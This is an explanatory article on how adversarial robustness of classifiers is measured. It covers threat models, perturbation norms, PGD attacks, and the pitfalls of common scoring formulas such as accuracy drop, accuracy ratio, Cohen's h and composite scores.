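# Adversarial robustness scores for classifiers: what the drop in performance under attack measures

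## How a classifier is tested under attack

A classifier is a program that gives each input one label from a fixed set. For example, it may name the animal in a photograph or label a file as malicious or harmless. The usual measure of its quality is clean accuracy, the share of unaltered test inputs that it labels correctly. An adversarial robustness score measures how much of that performance is left, or how much is lost, after someone alters the inputs to make the classifier fail.

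Adversarial robustness scores use several formulas, but the experiment varies little. A tester measures a classifier's accuracy on a test set, runs an attack on the same inputs, and measures the accuracy again. The tester then subtracts or divides the two accuracies to get the score. The meaning of the accuracy under attack depends on what the attacker is allowed to do and how well the attack searches for changes that cause errors.

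### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, within stated limits, so that a classifier mislabels it even though the correct label has not changed. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) illustrates this with two pictures of a panda that a person cannot tell apart. The network labels the original correctly and the altered one incorrectly.

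Two groups described the effect in 2013. Biggio, Corona and colleagues attacked detectors of malicious PDF files in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2017), first presented in 2013. The detectors classified each file using counts of about 100 keywords. The attack only added keywords, because adding content to a PDF is easy, while removing it tends to break the file. Against a linear support vector machine (a classifier that compares a weighted sum of the counts with a threshold), 5 to 10 additions were almost always enough to evade detection. *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* (2018), a survey of PDF attacks, credits this work with the first evidence that non-linear malware detectors can fail in the same way.

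In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term "adversarial examples". For every network and sample they tried, they produced a misclassified image that was hard to tell from the original. Other networks also misclassified some of these images, including networks trained on entirely separate data. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1, on pixels that run from 0 to 1, made handwritten digits barely readable, yet 51% of them were still classified correctly. Adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to 0%. The direction of a change can therefore matter far more than its size, so accuracy under random noise is a poor guide to accuracy under attack.

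### The threat model

A claim that a classifier is robust needs a threat model, which specifies what the attacker knows, what they may change and what resources they may use. Without one, the claim is either impossible to refute or trivially false, since an attacker who may replace a photograph of a panda with one of a bus can always change the classifier's output. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) divide the threat model into the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities.

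The attacker may aim for any wrong label (an untargeted attack) or one particular wrong label (a targeted attack). In malware detection, usually only attacks that make malware look harmless matter, because nobody gains much from making a harmless program look malicious.

The main distinction in what attackers know about a model is between white-box and black-box access. A white-box attacker knows the model completely, including its parameters. A black-box attacker lacks this full knowledge but may be able to send the model queries, and may see its probabilities or just its top label. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) notes that researchers have used these terms for slightly different settings, and argues that a convincing threat model should at least grant the attacker knowledge of the architecture and training algorithm, and the ability to send queries.

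Few real attackers know everything about a classifier, but Carlini and colleagues justify testing against one who does by citing Kerckhoffs' principle, the rule in cryptography that a system should stay secure even if its design is public. Resistance to white-box attacks also implies resistance to black-box ones, but not the reverse. An attacker with limited knowledge can also do almost as well as one with full knowledge. Biggio and colleagues simulated an attacker who had no access to the detector's parameters or training data, but who collected 100 files, used the detector to label them and trained a substitute on those labels. Attacks designed against the substitute evaded the real detector only slightly less often than attacks with perfect knowledge.

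### Measuring the size of a change

The attacker's capability is usually a perturbation budget, written ε, which is the largest change allowed to an input under a stated norm. A norm turns a list of pixel changes into a single number, and four are in common use. The ℓ0 norm counts the pixels that changed. The ℓ1 norm adds up the sizes of the changes, the ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of their squares (straight-line distance), and the ℓ∞ norm is the size of the largest change to any one pixel.

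Suppose an image has four pixels, with brightness values of 0.2, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.6. Raising the first by 0.3 and lowering the third by 0.4 changes two pixels, so ℓ0 is 2. For the same change, ℓ1 is 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7, ℓ2 is √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5, and ℓ∞ is 0.4. The table compares this change with two others.

| Change to the four pixels | ℓ0 | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.3, 0, −0.4, 0 | 2 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
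| +0.1, +0.1, +0.1, +0.1 | 4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| +0.4, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

An ℓ∞ budget of 0.1 allows the faint change to all four pixels but not the other two changes. An ℓ0 budget of 1 allows only the strong change to a single pixel. The faint four-pixel change and the strong single-pixel change are the same size in ℓ1. Readers therefore need to know the norm to interpret a value of ε.

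For colour photographs, a common ℓ∞ budget is 8/255, which lets each colour value change by at most 8 of its 255 steps. In the PDF attack, the ℓ1 norm was the number of keywords added to the file.

Testing this way requires assuming that a change within the budget doesn't alter the correct label. That assumption fails at large budgets. Carlini and colleagues point out that with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5, an attacker can turn any image into the same flat grey, so no classifier can do better than guessing.

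### Robust accuracy as a worst case

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs for which no allowed change causes an error. For a classifier $f$ and test inputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$ with correct labels $y_1, \dots, y_n$,

$$\text{robust accuracy}(\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \; \min_{x' :\, \|x'-x_i\| \le \varepsilon} \mathbf{1}[f(x') = y_i]$$

Here $x'$ runs over every valid input within distance ε of $x_i$, and the bracket is 1 if the classifier gets $x'$ right and 0 otherwise. Because of the minimum, $x_i$ counts as correct only if the classifier gets every such $x'$ right. These include the unaltered input, so robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy. It also cannot rise as ε grows, because the allowed region only expands.

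An average over random changes would be much easier to compute than the worst case, but it would miss rare failures. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails one time in a billion, where a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure. The exact worst case usually can't be computed. Even if each pixel of a 28-by-28 image could only go down, stay the same or go up by a fixed amount, there would be 3⁷⁸⁴ images to check, which is roughly a 1 followed by 374 zeros. Testers therefore search for a bad case instead of the exact worst one.

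### Projected gradient descent, step by step

The standard search is projected gradient descent (PGD), which *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) describes as arguably the most widely used attack of its kind. The 2013 attack on PDF detectors already had PGD's two main parts, a step along the gradient and a projection back into the budget. The version that became the benchmark comes from *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017).

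PGD tries to make a loss as large as possible within the budget. The loss is a number that rises smoothly as the classifier does worse, so it guides the search better than whether the prediction is correct, which stays the same until the label flips. The usual choice is cross-entropy, $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label. Cross-entropy is about 0.11 when $p_y$ is 90% and about 2.3 when it is 10%.

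It starts from a random point inside the budget around the original image. There it computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, which shows for each pixel whether brightening or darkening it slightly would raise the loss. (Training uses the same kind of calculation, except that training adjusts the network's parameters and leaves the image alone.) Under an ℓ∞ budget, the attack then moves every pixel by a fixed step α in whichever direction raises the loss. If the result lies outside the budget, the projection, written Π, puts it back at the nearest allowed point. One round is

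$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^{t} + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(f(x^{t}), y)\right)\right)$$

For ℓ∞, the projection clips each pixel to within ε of its original value. Suppose ε = 0.1, α = 0.025, and the random start moves a pixel from 0.50 to 0.56. If the first step brightens the pixel, it reaches 0.585. Another step in the same direction would take it to 0.61, outside the allowed range of 0.40 to 0.60, so the projection sets it to 0.60. It stays there unless the gradient changes sign. Another clip keeps all pixels between 0 and 1.

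After a set number of steps, the attack can restart from a new random point, since a search that got stuck from one start may succeed from another. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) used a typical setup of 20 steps, a step size of a quarter of ε and three random starts, and kept the classifier's worst result for each image. The older fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step of size ε from the original image.

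The result depends directly on how much effort the tester puts into the attack. Mądry and colleagues trained a network to classify the handwritten digits in the MNIST dataset, using adversarial training, in which the network learns from adversarial examples made during training. They tested the same network with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 and got the following results.

| Attack on the same network | Accuracy |
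|---|---|
| None | 98.8% |
| FGSM, one step | 95.6% |
| PGD, 40 steps, 1 start | 93.2% |
| PGD, 100 steps, 1 start | 91.8% |
| PGD, 40 steps, 20 starts | 90.4% |
| PGD, 100 steps, 20 starts | 89.3% |

The attacker's access to the network also affects the score. Their network for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, had 87.3% clean accuracy and 50.0% under seven steps of white-box PGD. Accuracy was 64.2% when they prepared the attack images on an independently trained copy of the network instead, and 86.0% when they used a copy without adversarial training. Someone who ran only the last test would have concluded that the attack had almost no effect.

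### Why an attack gives only an upper bound

Suppose a classifier labels 900 of 1,000 test inputs correctly when they are clean, and 550 after an attack. The attack has produced 350 adversarial examples, which anyone can confirm by running the classifier on them. Together with the 100 inputs that were wrong from the start, that makes 450 certain failures. For the other 550, we know only that this search, with these settings, found no adversarial example. True robust accuracy is therefore at most 55%, but it could be 40% or even zero.

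A failed search is weak evidence of robustness because searches can fail for unrelated reasons. In the 2013 PDF experiments, neural networks at first looked much harder to evade than support vector machines. Biggio and colleagues traced this to flat regions, where the gradient is close to zero and the search stops after a few steps. When they added a term that pushed the altered files to resemble legitimate ones, the search could continue and evasion became much more successful.

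When a network assigns nearly 100% probability to the correct label, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero. This makes PGD ineffective, because it uses that gradient to search for adversarial inputs. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) took a published CIFAR-10 model with this problem and divided its raw output scores by a constant. The division changed none of the model's decisions, so its true robust accuracy stayed the same, but PGD now gave a much lower and more accurate estimate of it.

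Some reported accuracies are impossible. Mądry and colleagues cite a paper that tested only with FGSM and claimed 70% accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.7. At that budget, an attacker can turn every image into the same flat grey, so no classifier could tell the classes apart.

Some evidence supports trusting PGD. Mądry and colleagues restarted it 100,000 times around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. But they granted that isolated points with much higher loss could exist. Their evidence also comes from their own networks, so it may not apply to a defence that distorts gradients.

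Testers can catch some searches that miss inputs that would fool the classifier. Carlini and colleagues recommend doubling the number of steps to see whether the classifier gets more inputs wrong, and checking that a larger perturbation budget never makes the attack less successful. They also advise against treating a low step count as part of the threat model, since hardly any real attacker could run 100 steps but not 1,000.

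Running several different attacks tightens the bound further if the tester counts an input as misclassified when any attack succeeds on it. Suppose the first attack leaves 550 of the 1,000 inputs correct and a second, seemingly weaker attack leaves 600. If the second attack breaks 70 inputs that survived the first, only 480 survive both, and the bound drops from 55% to 48%. *RobustBench* (2020), a leaderboard, uses this method with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. The result is still an upper bound, however many attacks the tester adds. A lower bound, such as certified accuracy, requires a mathematical proof.

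### Fixed budgets and smallest changes

PGD is a fixed-budget attack, meaning that the tester chooses ε and the attack looks for a change within that limit that causes an error. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) contrasts fixed-budget attacks with minimum-norm attacks, which look for the smallest change that causes an error, however large that change is.

Szegedy and colleagues used a method from the second family. For an image $x$ and a chosen wrong label $l$, they looked for the change $r$ with the smallest ℓ2 norm such that $f(x + r) = l$ and every pixel stayed between 0 and 1. Finding the exact minimum is hard, so they approximated it by minimizing a weighted sum of the size of the change and the loss, adjusting the weight until the label changed to $l$. *DeepFool* (2015), a later attack of this type, defines a classifier's robustness at a point as the size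 of the smallest change that alters its label.

An input survives a budget of ε exactly when the smallest change that makes the classifier wrong is larger than ε. Suppose a minimum-norm attack on five images returns distances of 0 (the classifier was already wrong), 0.01, 0.03, 0.05 and 0.12. That single run gives an estimated robust accuracy of 60% at ε = 0.02, 40% at ε = 0.04 and 20% at ε = 0.1. A fixed-budget attack needs a new run for each ε, or a search over budgets for each image. Robust accuracy at one budget can be a poor guide to robust accuracy at another. Durgule tested a small network that had been adversarially trained on pictures of clothing at ε = 0.1, and measured 72.98% at that budget and 8.35% at ε = 0.2.

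Minimum-norm attacks also give only upper bounds. An attack may miss the smallest change that causes a misclassification and return a larger one, so the measured distances, and any robust accuracy computed from them, can be too high.

These attacks have no limit on how much they can change an input, so their success rate should always be 100%, and testers report the mean or median distance instead. That distance can also mislead. In the digit experiments of Szegedy and colleagues, it took an average distortion of 0.14 per pixel to make a simple linear classifier under very heavy regularisation (a penalty that keeps its weights small) get every training image wrong, but only 0.058 for a network with two hidden layers. By distance the linear classifier was more than twice as robust, but it also mislabelled 20% of clean test digits, against 1.64% for the network.

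## The formulas in use and what follows from them

A classifier has clean accuracy $A$ and accuracy under attack $A'$. Two reasonable formulas for combining them can rank the same two classifiers in opposite orders.

It is hard to tell a score's formula from its name. Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026) point out in *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* that the field has no universal robustness metric. "Adversarial Robustness Score" has no agreed formula either. In one benchmark, a score with that exact name does not use accuracy at all, and elsewhere very similar names refer to ratios, averages and weighted combinations.

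### Subtracting and dividing

The absolute drop is $A - A'$, in percentage points. The relative drop is $(A - A')/A$, and the accuracy ratio is $A'/A$. The relative drop and the accuracy ratio add up to 1, so each determines the other.

These quantities have several names. Researchers working on language models call the relative drop the "performance drop rate", as in the PromptRobust benchmark of adversarial prompts. Silva and colleagues call it "attack deterioration". *ARBiBench* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) calls the accuracy ratio "normalized adversarial accuracy".

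White-box PGD reduced the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network from 87.3% to 50.0%. That is an absolute drop of 37.3 points, a relative drop of 42.7% and an accuracy ratio of 0.573. Saying that accuracy "fell by 40%" is ambiguous unless the writer specifies whether the drop is absolute or relative.

The following table compares two invented models, C and D.

| Score | Formula | Model C | Model D | Better model |
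|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | $A$ | 90% | 50% | C |
| Accuracy under attack | $A'$ | 60% | 30% | C |
| Absolute drop | $A - A'$ | 30 points | 20 points | D |
| Relative drop | $(A - A')/A$ | 33.3% | 40% | C |
| Accuracy ratio | $A'/A$ | 0.667 | 0.6 | C |

D looks better than C only by absolute drop. D starts at 50% accuracy, so it can lose at most 50 points, while C starts at 90% and can lose 90. Because C loses 30 points, the absolute and relative drops disagree whenever D loses between 16.7 and 30. If D lost less than 16.7 points, it would look better by both measures, but C would still classify more attacked inputs correctly, since even with no loss D would get 50% right under attack, against 60% for C.

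When a tester compares several attacks on one classifier, all the formulas rank the attacks in the same order. $A$ is the same for every attack, so the attack with the lowest $A'$ also gives the largest absolute drop, the largest relative drop and the smallest ratio. The formulas can produce different rankings only when the comparison is between classifiers with different clean accuracies.

### The case for dividing

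Zhao and colleagues chose the ratio to compare models with different clean accuracies. They compared seven ways of binarizing the same neural network architecture with an ordinary full-precision version. Binarized networks are small and fast because their weights and internal signals can only be +1 or −1. A network may get few attacked images right because the attack works well on it or because it was never very accurate, and accuracy on attacked images, which they describe as the traditional measure, doesn't separate these two effects.

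Dividing by $A$ is meant to isolate the first effect. If an attack never turns an error into a correct answer, the ratio is the chance that a correct answer stays correct under attack, which is 67% for C and 60% for D. The ratio is therefore useful for judging whether a design choice makes a network more fragile. In one ARBiBench test, which used PGD on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.03, the full-precision network kept 7.87% of its clean accuracy. The best binarized network kept 4.64%, and two binarized networks kept none.

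Someone choosing a model to deploy wants to know what fraction of attacked inputs it will classify correctly. To get that from the ratio, they have to multiply it by clean accuracy.

Dividing accuracy under attack by clean accuracy also makes weak classifiers look more robust when an attack reduces all classifiers to guessing. Under FGSM with large budgets, Zhao and colleagues found that all their models levelled off at about 10% accuracy, which they attribute to the weakness of a one-step attack and to random choice among ten classes. If two classifiers fall to 10% accuracy, one from 90% and the other from 50%, their ratios are 0.11 and 0.20. The second appears to have kept almost twice as much of its performance, although both are guessing.

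### Perfect scores for poor classifiers

The extreme case is a classifier that gives the same answer to every input. With ten equally common classes, it is right 10% of the time, and its accuracy stays the same under attack because no change to the input can alter its answer. It therefore gets a perfect robustness score on any measure that counts only lost accuracy. Its absolute and relative drops are zero, its accuracy ratio is 1, and no attack overturns any of its correct answers.

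Reporting $A'$ next to the drop shows that this classifier is poor, because 10% is plainly a bad result. That check fails when one class is much more common than the others. Suppose 950 of 1,000 files are harmless and 50 are malware. A program that labels every file harmless has 95% accuracy before and after any attack, so its drop is zero, but it never detects malware. The tester would have to measure accuracy on the malware separately. That accuracy is 0% before and after the attack, so the relative drop is zero divided by zero, which is undefined.

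A classifier can also reduce its drop in accuracy by doing worse on clean inputs. Model C gets 900 of 1,000 inputs right when they are clean and 600 under attack. If we modify it to mislabel the 300 vulnerable inputs even when they are clean, its clean accuracy falls to 60%, its accuracy under attack stays at 60%, and the drop disappears. The accuracy ratio rises from 0.667 to 1, although the new model is no better on any attacked input and worse on 300 clean ones. A real defence can improve its score in the same way if it lowers clean accuracy mostly on inputs that the model would have misclassified under attack anyway.

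A milder version of the problem appears in real results. Ackerman, Rabinovich and colleagues (2024), in *A Novel Metric for Measuring the Robustness of Large Language Models*, tested seven language models on questions with harmless changes such as typos, altered capitals and paraphrases. On the factual questions in PopQA, Flan-T5-XXL answered 13% correctly both before and after the changes, while Mixtral-Instruct fell from 39% to 36%. Flan-T5-XXL lost less, but Mixtral-Instruct still answered almost three times as many of the altered questions correctly. Ackerman and colleagues treat robustness and performance as separate properties because a model can be robust and still perform badly.

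### Which inputs count

$A$ and $A'$ are totals, so they don't show what happened to individual inputs. Suppose a classifier gets 800 of 1,000 clean inputs right. After a perturbation, it still gets 500 of those 800 right, and it now gets 40 of the other 200 right.

| | Right after the change | Wrong after the change | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right when clean | 500 | 300 | 800 |
| Wrong when clean | 40 | 160 | 200 |
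| Total | 540 | 460 | 1,000 |

Clean accuracy is 80% (800 of 1,000 inputs) and accuracy after the change is 54% (540 inputs), so the accuracy ratio is 540/800 = 0.675. The 540 include 40 inputs that the classifier got wrong before the change and right after it. Without them, the ratio is 500/800 = 0.625.

Tang, Gong and colleagues (2021), in *Robust ART*, use the second calculation. Their benchmark, RobustART, compares image classifiers on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. It covers 49 architectures designed by people and more than 1,200 found by automated search. For a single attack that turns each input $x_i$ into $x_i'$, their "Adversarial Robustness" is

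$$\text{AR} = \frac{\sum_i \mathbf{1}[f(x_i) = y_i] \cdot \mathbf{1}[f(x_i') = y_i]}{\sum_i \mathbf{1}[f(x_i) = y_i]}$$

The denominator counts the inputs that the classifier gets right when they are clean, and the numerator counts those it still gets right after the attack. Tang and colleagues subtracted the attack success rate, which describes how effective an attack is, from 1 to get a score that describes the model. The attack success rate here is conditional because it covers only inputs that the classifier got right before the attack. In the example it is 300/800, or 37.5%.

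Because the benchmark's score divides accuracy under attack by clean accuracy, one architecture can rank above another while classifying fewer attacked images correctly. A network with 78% clean accuracy that keeps 60% of its correct answers under attack classifies 46.8% of attacked images correctly. Another with 72% clean accuracy that keeps 63% has a higher score but classifies only 45.4% correctly. The five architectures with the best scores under AutoAttack are all vision transformers, and none is among the top five for clean accuracy, so they may not all classify more attacked images correctly than every architecture ranked below them.

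The HEART library's *Evaluation Metrics*, a page of documentation for a model-testing toolkit, uses separate terms for the two groups of inputs. "Robust performance" is performance after an attack on all samples, and "adversarial performance" is performance after an attack on the samples that the model originally got right. In the example, robust accuracy in this sense is 54% and adversarial accuracy is 62.5%. (This "robust accuracy" is the result of one attack, not the worst case.)

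According to the documentation, the difference between clean accuracy and either figure indicates robustness. The first difference is the ordinary absolute drop, 80 − 54 = 26 points. The second, 80 − 62.5 = 17.5 points, is hard to interpret because it subtracts a share of 800 inputs from a share of 1,000. If an attack had no effect, adversarial accuracy would be 100% and the difference would be −20 points. If a classifier with 50% clean accuracy lost half its correct answers, the difference would be zero. Adversarial accuracy is more informative on its own than in this subtraction.

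"Attack success rate" is ambiguous in the same way. Testers can also disagree about what counts as a success. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three definitions of an adversarial example. An altered input may count as adversarial if the classifier gives it (1) a different label from the one it gave the original, (2) a label that is wrong for the altered input, or (3) a label that is wrong for the original input. The second and third definitions agree if the alteration doesn't change the correct label. The first can disagree with both, because the alteration may turn a wrong prediction into a correct one.

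If 30 of the 160 inputs that were misclassified both times changed from one wrong label to another, the same experiment gives four different percentages.

| What the tester counts | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers overturned, among inputs right when clean | 300/800 | 37.5% |
| Correct answers overturned, among all inputs | 300/1,000 | 30% |
| All wrong answers after the change | 460/1,000 | 46% |
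| All changed predictions | (300 + 40 + 30)/1,000 | 37% |

Much of this disagreement disappears when the classifier is very accurate and the perturbations are small. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues note that their three definitions are then nearly equivalent. How the tester treats inputs that were misclassified before the attack hardly matters at 99% clean accuracy, since they make up at most 1% of the inputs, but it matters a great deal at 50%.

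Under the worst-case definition of robust accuracy, the gap between 0.675 and 0.625 cannot arise, because an input the model misclassifies when clean also counts as an error under attack. A tester can apply the same rule by attacking only the inputs the model classified correctly and counting the rest as errors. The gap reappears when the tester scores only the altered inputs and the changes were not designed to fool the model being tested, as with adversarial images made on another network or ordinary typos.

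### When performance goes up

Typos and paraphrases can help a model as well as harm it. Ackerman and colleagues asked Llama2-chat whether the derivative of a continuous function is always continuous, and gave it a passage containing the answer. The model answered incorrectly when the question was all in lower case, but correctly when the question was all in capitals or had only its first letter capitalized and no question mark.

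They raise two objections to using the performance drop rate for changes like these. They calculate it separately for each question, as

$$\text{drop rate} = 1 - \frac{s'}{s}$$

where $s$ is the score on the original question and $s'$ is the average score on its altered versions.

One objection is that the formula is asymmetric. A fall from 0.8 to 0.1 gives a drop rate of 0.875, while a rise from 0.1 to 0.8 gives −7. This asymmetry distorts the average drop rate. On a test with just these two questions, the mean score would be 0.45 both before and after, but the mean drop rate would be about −3.06, as if performance had roughly quadrupled. Calculating the drop rate from the two mean scores instead would give zero.

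The other objection is that the drop rate divides by the original score, so it is undefined when that score is zero and the altered versions do better. Testers usually leave such questions out of the average, which can bias it. The question about derivatives, for example, would be left out.

The two problems affect different kinds of data. When each original answer is either right or wrong, $s$ is 1 or 0. The score can't rise from 1, and the drop rate is undefined for a rise from 0, so a value like −7 never occurs. Every improvement is therefore left out of the average, which can only show losses. In the example with 1,000 inputs, 300 have a drop rate of 1 and 660 have a drop rate of 0, including the inputs that are wrong both times, which Ackerman and colleagues set to 0 by convention. The 40 improvements have no drop rate. The average is 300/960, or 31.25%, whereas the relative drop in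 total accuracy is 32.5%.

Both objections are weak when the relative drop is calculated once, from the totals, under an attack designed for the model. A usable classifier has a clean accuracy well above zero, and its accuracy rarely rises under such an attack. Ackerman and colleagues say that improvement is not typical of adversarial tests, and their criticism concerns tests that use harmless changes.

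Their alternative is Cohen's h, a standard statistical measure of the difference between two proportions:

$$h = 2\arcsin\sqrt{s'} - 2\arcsin\sqrt{s}$$

Dividing Cohen's h by π gives a measure that runs from −1 to 1. A fall from 0.8 to 0.1 becomes −0.5, and the reverse becomes +0.5. The measure is defined for every pair of scores, including those that start at zero. It also has rule-of-thumb thresholds for small, medium and large differences, which the drop rate lacks.

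Cohen's h is harder to interpret because it isn't a share of anything. It gives more weight to changes near 0 and 1, so a fall from 100% to 90% counts about three times as much as a fall from 55% to 45%. D again appears more robust than C, the more accurate model. C's fall from 90% to 60% gives −0.23, and D's fall from 50% to 30% gives −0.13.

Ackerman and colleagues also averaged the size of each change, ignoring its direction. For Llama3-Instruct on PopQA, mean accuracy fell from 37% to 33% and the mean normalized h was −0.04, but its mean absolute value was 0.15. Many questions became easier and others harder, and these changes mostly cancelled out. A small drop in mean accuracy can therefore hide a lot of instability on individual questions.

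### A score that ignores direction

The score actually named "Adversarial Robustness Score" comes from Wang (2026), in *MIRROR*, a benchmark of whether language models know the limits of their own abilities. It measures behaviour through five channels: how many points a model bets on its answer, whether it declines to answer, whether it chooses an easy or a hard question, whether it hands the task to a tool, and how much it hedges in free text. Each model goes through 320 adversarial trials and 320 matched clean ones. For each of the $n$ combinations of attack type and channel, let $\bar{s}$ be the average signal in the clean trials and $\bar{s}'$ the average in the adversarial ones, both on a normalized scale. The score is

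$$\text{ARS} = \frac{1}{n}\sum \left(1 - |\bar{s}' - \bar{s}|\right)$$

A model whose behaviour stays the same on average scores 1. Because of the absolute value, a rise in the average bet from 0.5 to 0.7 under attack reduces the score as much as a fall from 0.7 to 0.5. But betting less may be a sensible response to an attempt to mislead the model.

Since the formula compares averages, opposite changes within one combination also cancel out. If the signal rose by 0.3 in half the trials and fell by 0.3 in the other half, the difference would be zero and the model would get the highest possible score.

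The score measures stable behaviour and doesn't depend on whether the answers are right. The 14 models Wang scored ranged from 0.937 to 0.991. gpt-oss-120b scored highest, although it answered only 28.0% of the benchmark's ordinary questions correctly, the second-lowest result of the 16 models in the study. The score therefore isn't comparable with accuracy-based scores that have the same name.

Applied to accuracy, the same formula would be $1 - |A - A'|$. Model C would score 0.70 and model D 0.80, the same order as ranking by absolute drop. A model whose accuracy rose from 50% to 70% would also score 0.80, because the formula treats a gain the same as a loss.

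### Scores that combine several quantities

A composite score also requires choosing how much weight to give each part. *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification* (Heinrich, Rauch and colleagues, 2025) uses a composite score from earlier work, the Total Adversarial Robustness Score (TARS), to test networks that identify birds from sound recordings. TARS combines the loss of performance with how far an attacker can push the network's internal representation of a recording towards a chosen target.

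The first part is the Performance Robustness Score (PRS). With $P$ for clean performance and $P'$ for performance under attack,

$$\text{PRS} = \min\left(\exp\left(1 - \frac{P}{P' + \eta}\right), 1\right)$$

where η is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Heinrich and colleagues measure performance by how well the network ranks recordings for each species, but accuracy would fit the formula equally well. Apart from η, PRS depends only on the ratio $P'/P$, so it ranks models in the same order as that ratio. The scale is very different, though. Keeping 90% of clean performance gives a PRS of 0.89, keeping half gives 0.37, and keeping a quarter gives 0.05.

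The exponential can make improvements look dramatic. Under one attack with a budget of 0.05, adversarial training raised the PRS of AudioProtoPNet from 0.02 to 0.56. On a single test set, this 28-fold increase would correspond to roughly tripling the share of clean performance kept under attack, from about 20% to 63%.

The cap at 1 removes the large negative values that the drop rate can produce, but it hides any improvement. The formula also gives complete failure a perfect score. If $P$ and $P'$ are both zero, the fraction is zero, the exponential is about 2.7, and the cap reduces it to 1.

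The second part, the Deformation Robustness Score (DRS), has the same form, with distances in place of performance. It compares how far the network's representation was from the attacker's target before the attack with how far it is afterwards. If the attack halves the distance, DRS is 0.37. TARS then combines the two:

$$\text{TARS}_\beta = (1 + \beta^2)\,\frac{\text{PRS} \cdot \text{DRS}}{\beta^2 \cdot \text{PRS} + \text{DRS}}$$

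TARS approaches PRS as the weight β approaches zero, and approaches DRS as β grows. When β is 1, PRS and DRS count equally, and a low value in either keeps TARS low. For example, if one is 1.0 and the other is 0.1, TARS is 0.18, while an ordinary average would be 0.55.

Suppose model E has a PRS of 0.8 and a DRS of 0.4, and model F has the reverse.

| β | Model E | Model F |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.44 |
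| 1 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 0.44 | 0.67 |

The attack results are the same in every row, so only β determines which model scores higher. The ranking can reverse like this whenever each model is ahead on one part of the score. Heinrich and colleagues set β to 1 and report that, at a budget of 0.1, adversarial training raised AudioProtoPNet's mean TARS from 0.27 to 0.65. A reader who cares only about correct identification would need the PRS separately.

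Silva and colleagues built a composite score into AURORA, a tool for testing classifiers on tabular data such as network traffic records. Its formula gives equal weight to three percentages:

$$\text{score} = 100 - \frac{\text{DAASR} + \text{DAMR} + \text{AD}}{3}$$

DAASR is the attack success rate, which here means the share of attacked records that end up in the attacker's chosen class. DAMR is the "misclassification rate", the share of predictions that change, whether or not they were right. The DA in both names means that the tool adjusts the rate for distance, giving less weight to attacks whose changes are implausibly large. AD is attack deterioration, the relative drop in accuracy. AURORA labels scores up to 20 "not robust" and scores from 61 to 80 "robust".

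Silva and colleagues tested an intrusion detector on 1,000 records. Its accuracy on clean data was 99.3%. Among attacks that respected the format of the data, the highest success rate was 84.53%, the highest misclassification rate was 89.2% and the highest deterioration was 88.62%. These average 87.45, and subtracting that from 100 gives a score of about 13. Averaging the results of all the attacks instead gave a score of 65, partly because one attack produced no adversarial examples.

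Two of the three parts, the misclassification rate and deterioration, measure almost the same thing here, because when a classifier is nearly always right, a changed prediction is nearly always a new error. Equal weights therefore give about two thirds of the score to general errors and one third to targeted ones. The percentages also have different denominators. One attack moved all 737 eligible records into the target class, for a success rate of 100%, but its misclassification rate was 73.7% because the other 263 records were already in that class.

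The distance adjustment has a larger effect. An attack counts in full up to a threshold distance, after which its weight falls steadily to 0.1 at twice the threshold and then continues towards zero. One attack that ignored the data format reduced accuracy to 18.8% and changed 81.8% of predictions. Its distance was 147.22, against a threshold of 4.03, so the adjustment reduced the 81.8% to 0.12%.

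Deterioration has no such adjustment. With attacks of this kind, the worst-case values were 0.14% and 0.12% for the two adjusted parts and 81.07% for deterioration, and the detector scored 73, or "robust". Silva and colleagues warn against judging the detector by that score, and give it as an example of how unsuitable attacks can mislead a user. The formula makes this mistake easy because, when the two adjusted parts are close to zero, the score can't fall much below 66.7, even if the classifier gets every attacked record wrong. With all the weight on deterioration, the same results would give a score of 19, which AURORA labels "not robust".

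## How the choice of baseline changes the result

Researchers usually measure the drop from the classifier's own clean accuracy, so the drop does not include any clean accuracy lost in making the classifier robust. Suppose adversarial training lowers a network's clean accuracy from 96% to 87%, and an attack then lowers its accuracy to 50%. The drop is 37 points from the defended network's clean accuracy and 46 points from the undefended network's. Some scores use an unrelated network as the baseline, and in tests of language models the baseline can depend on which prompts the testers picked.

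### The clean accuracy that defences give up

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares the clean accuracy of 186 adversarially trained models from the RobustBench leaderboard with that of "vanilla" models, which had no adversarial training. Every accuracy comes from existing leaderboards, code libraries and papers.

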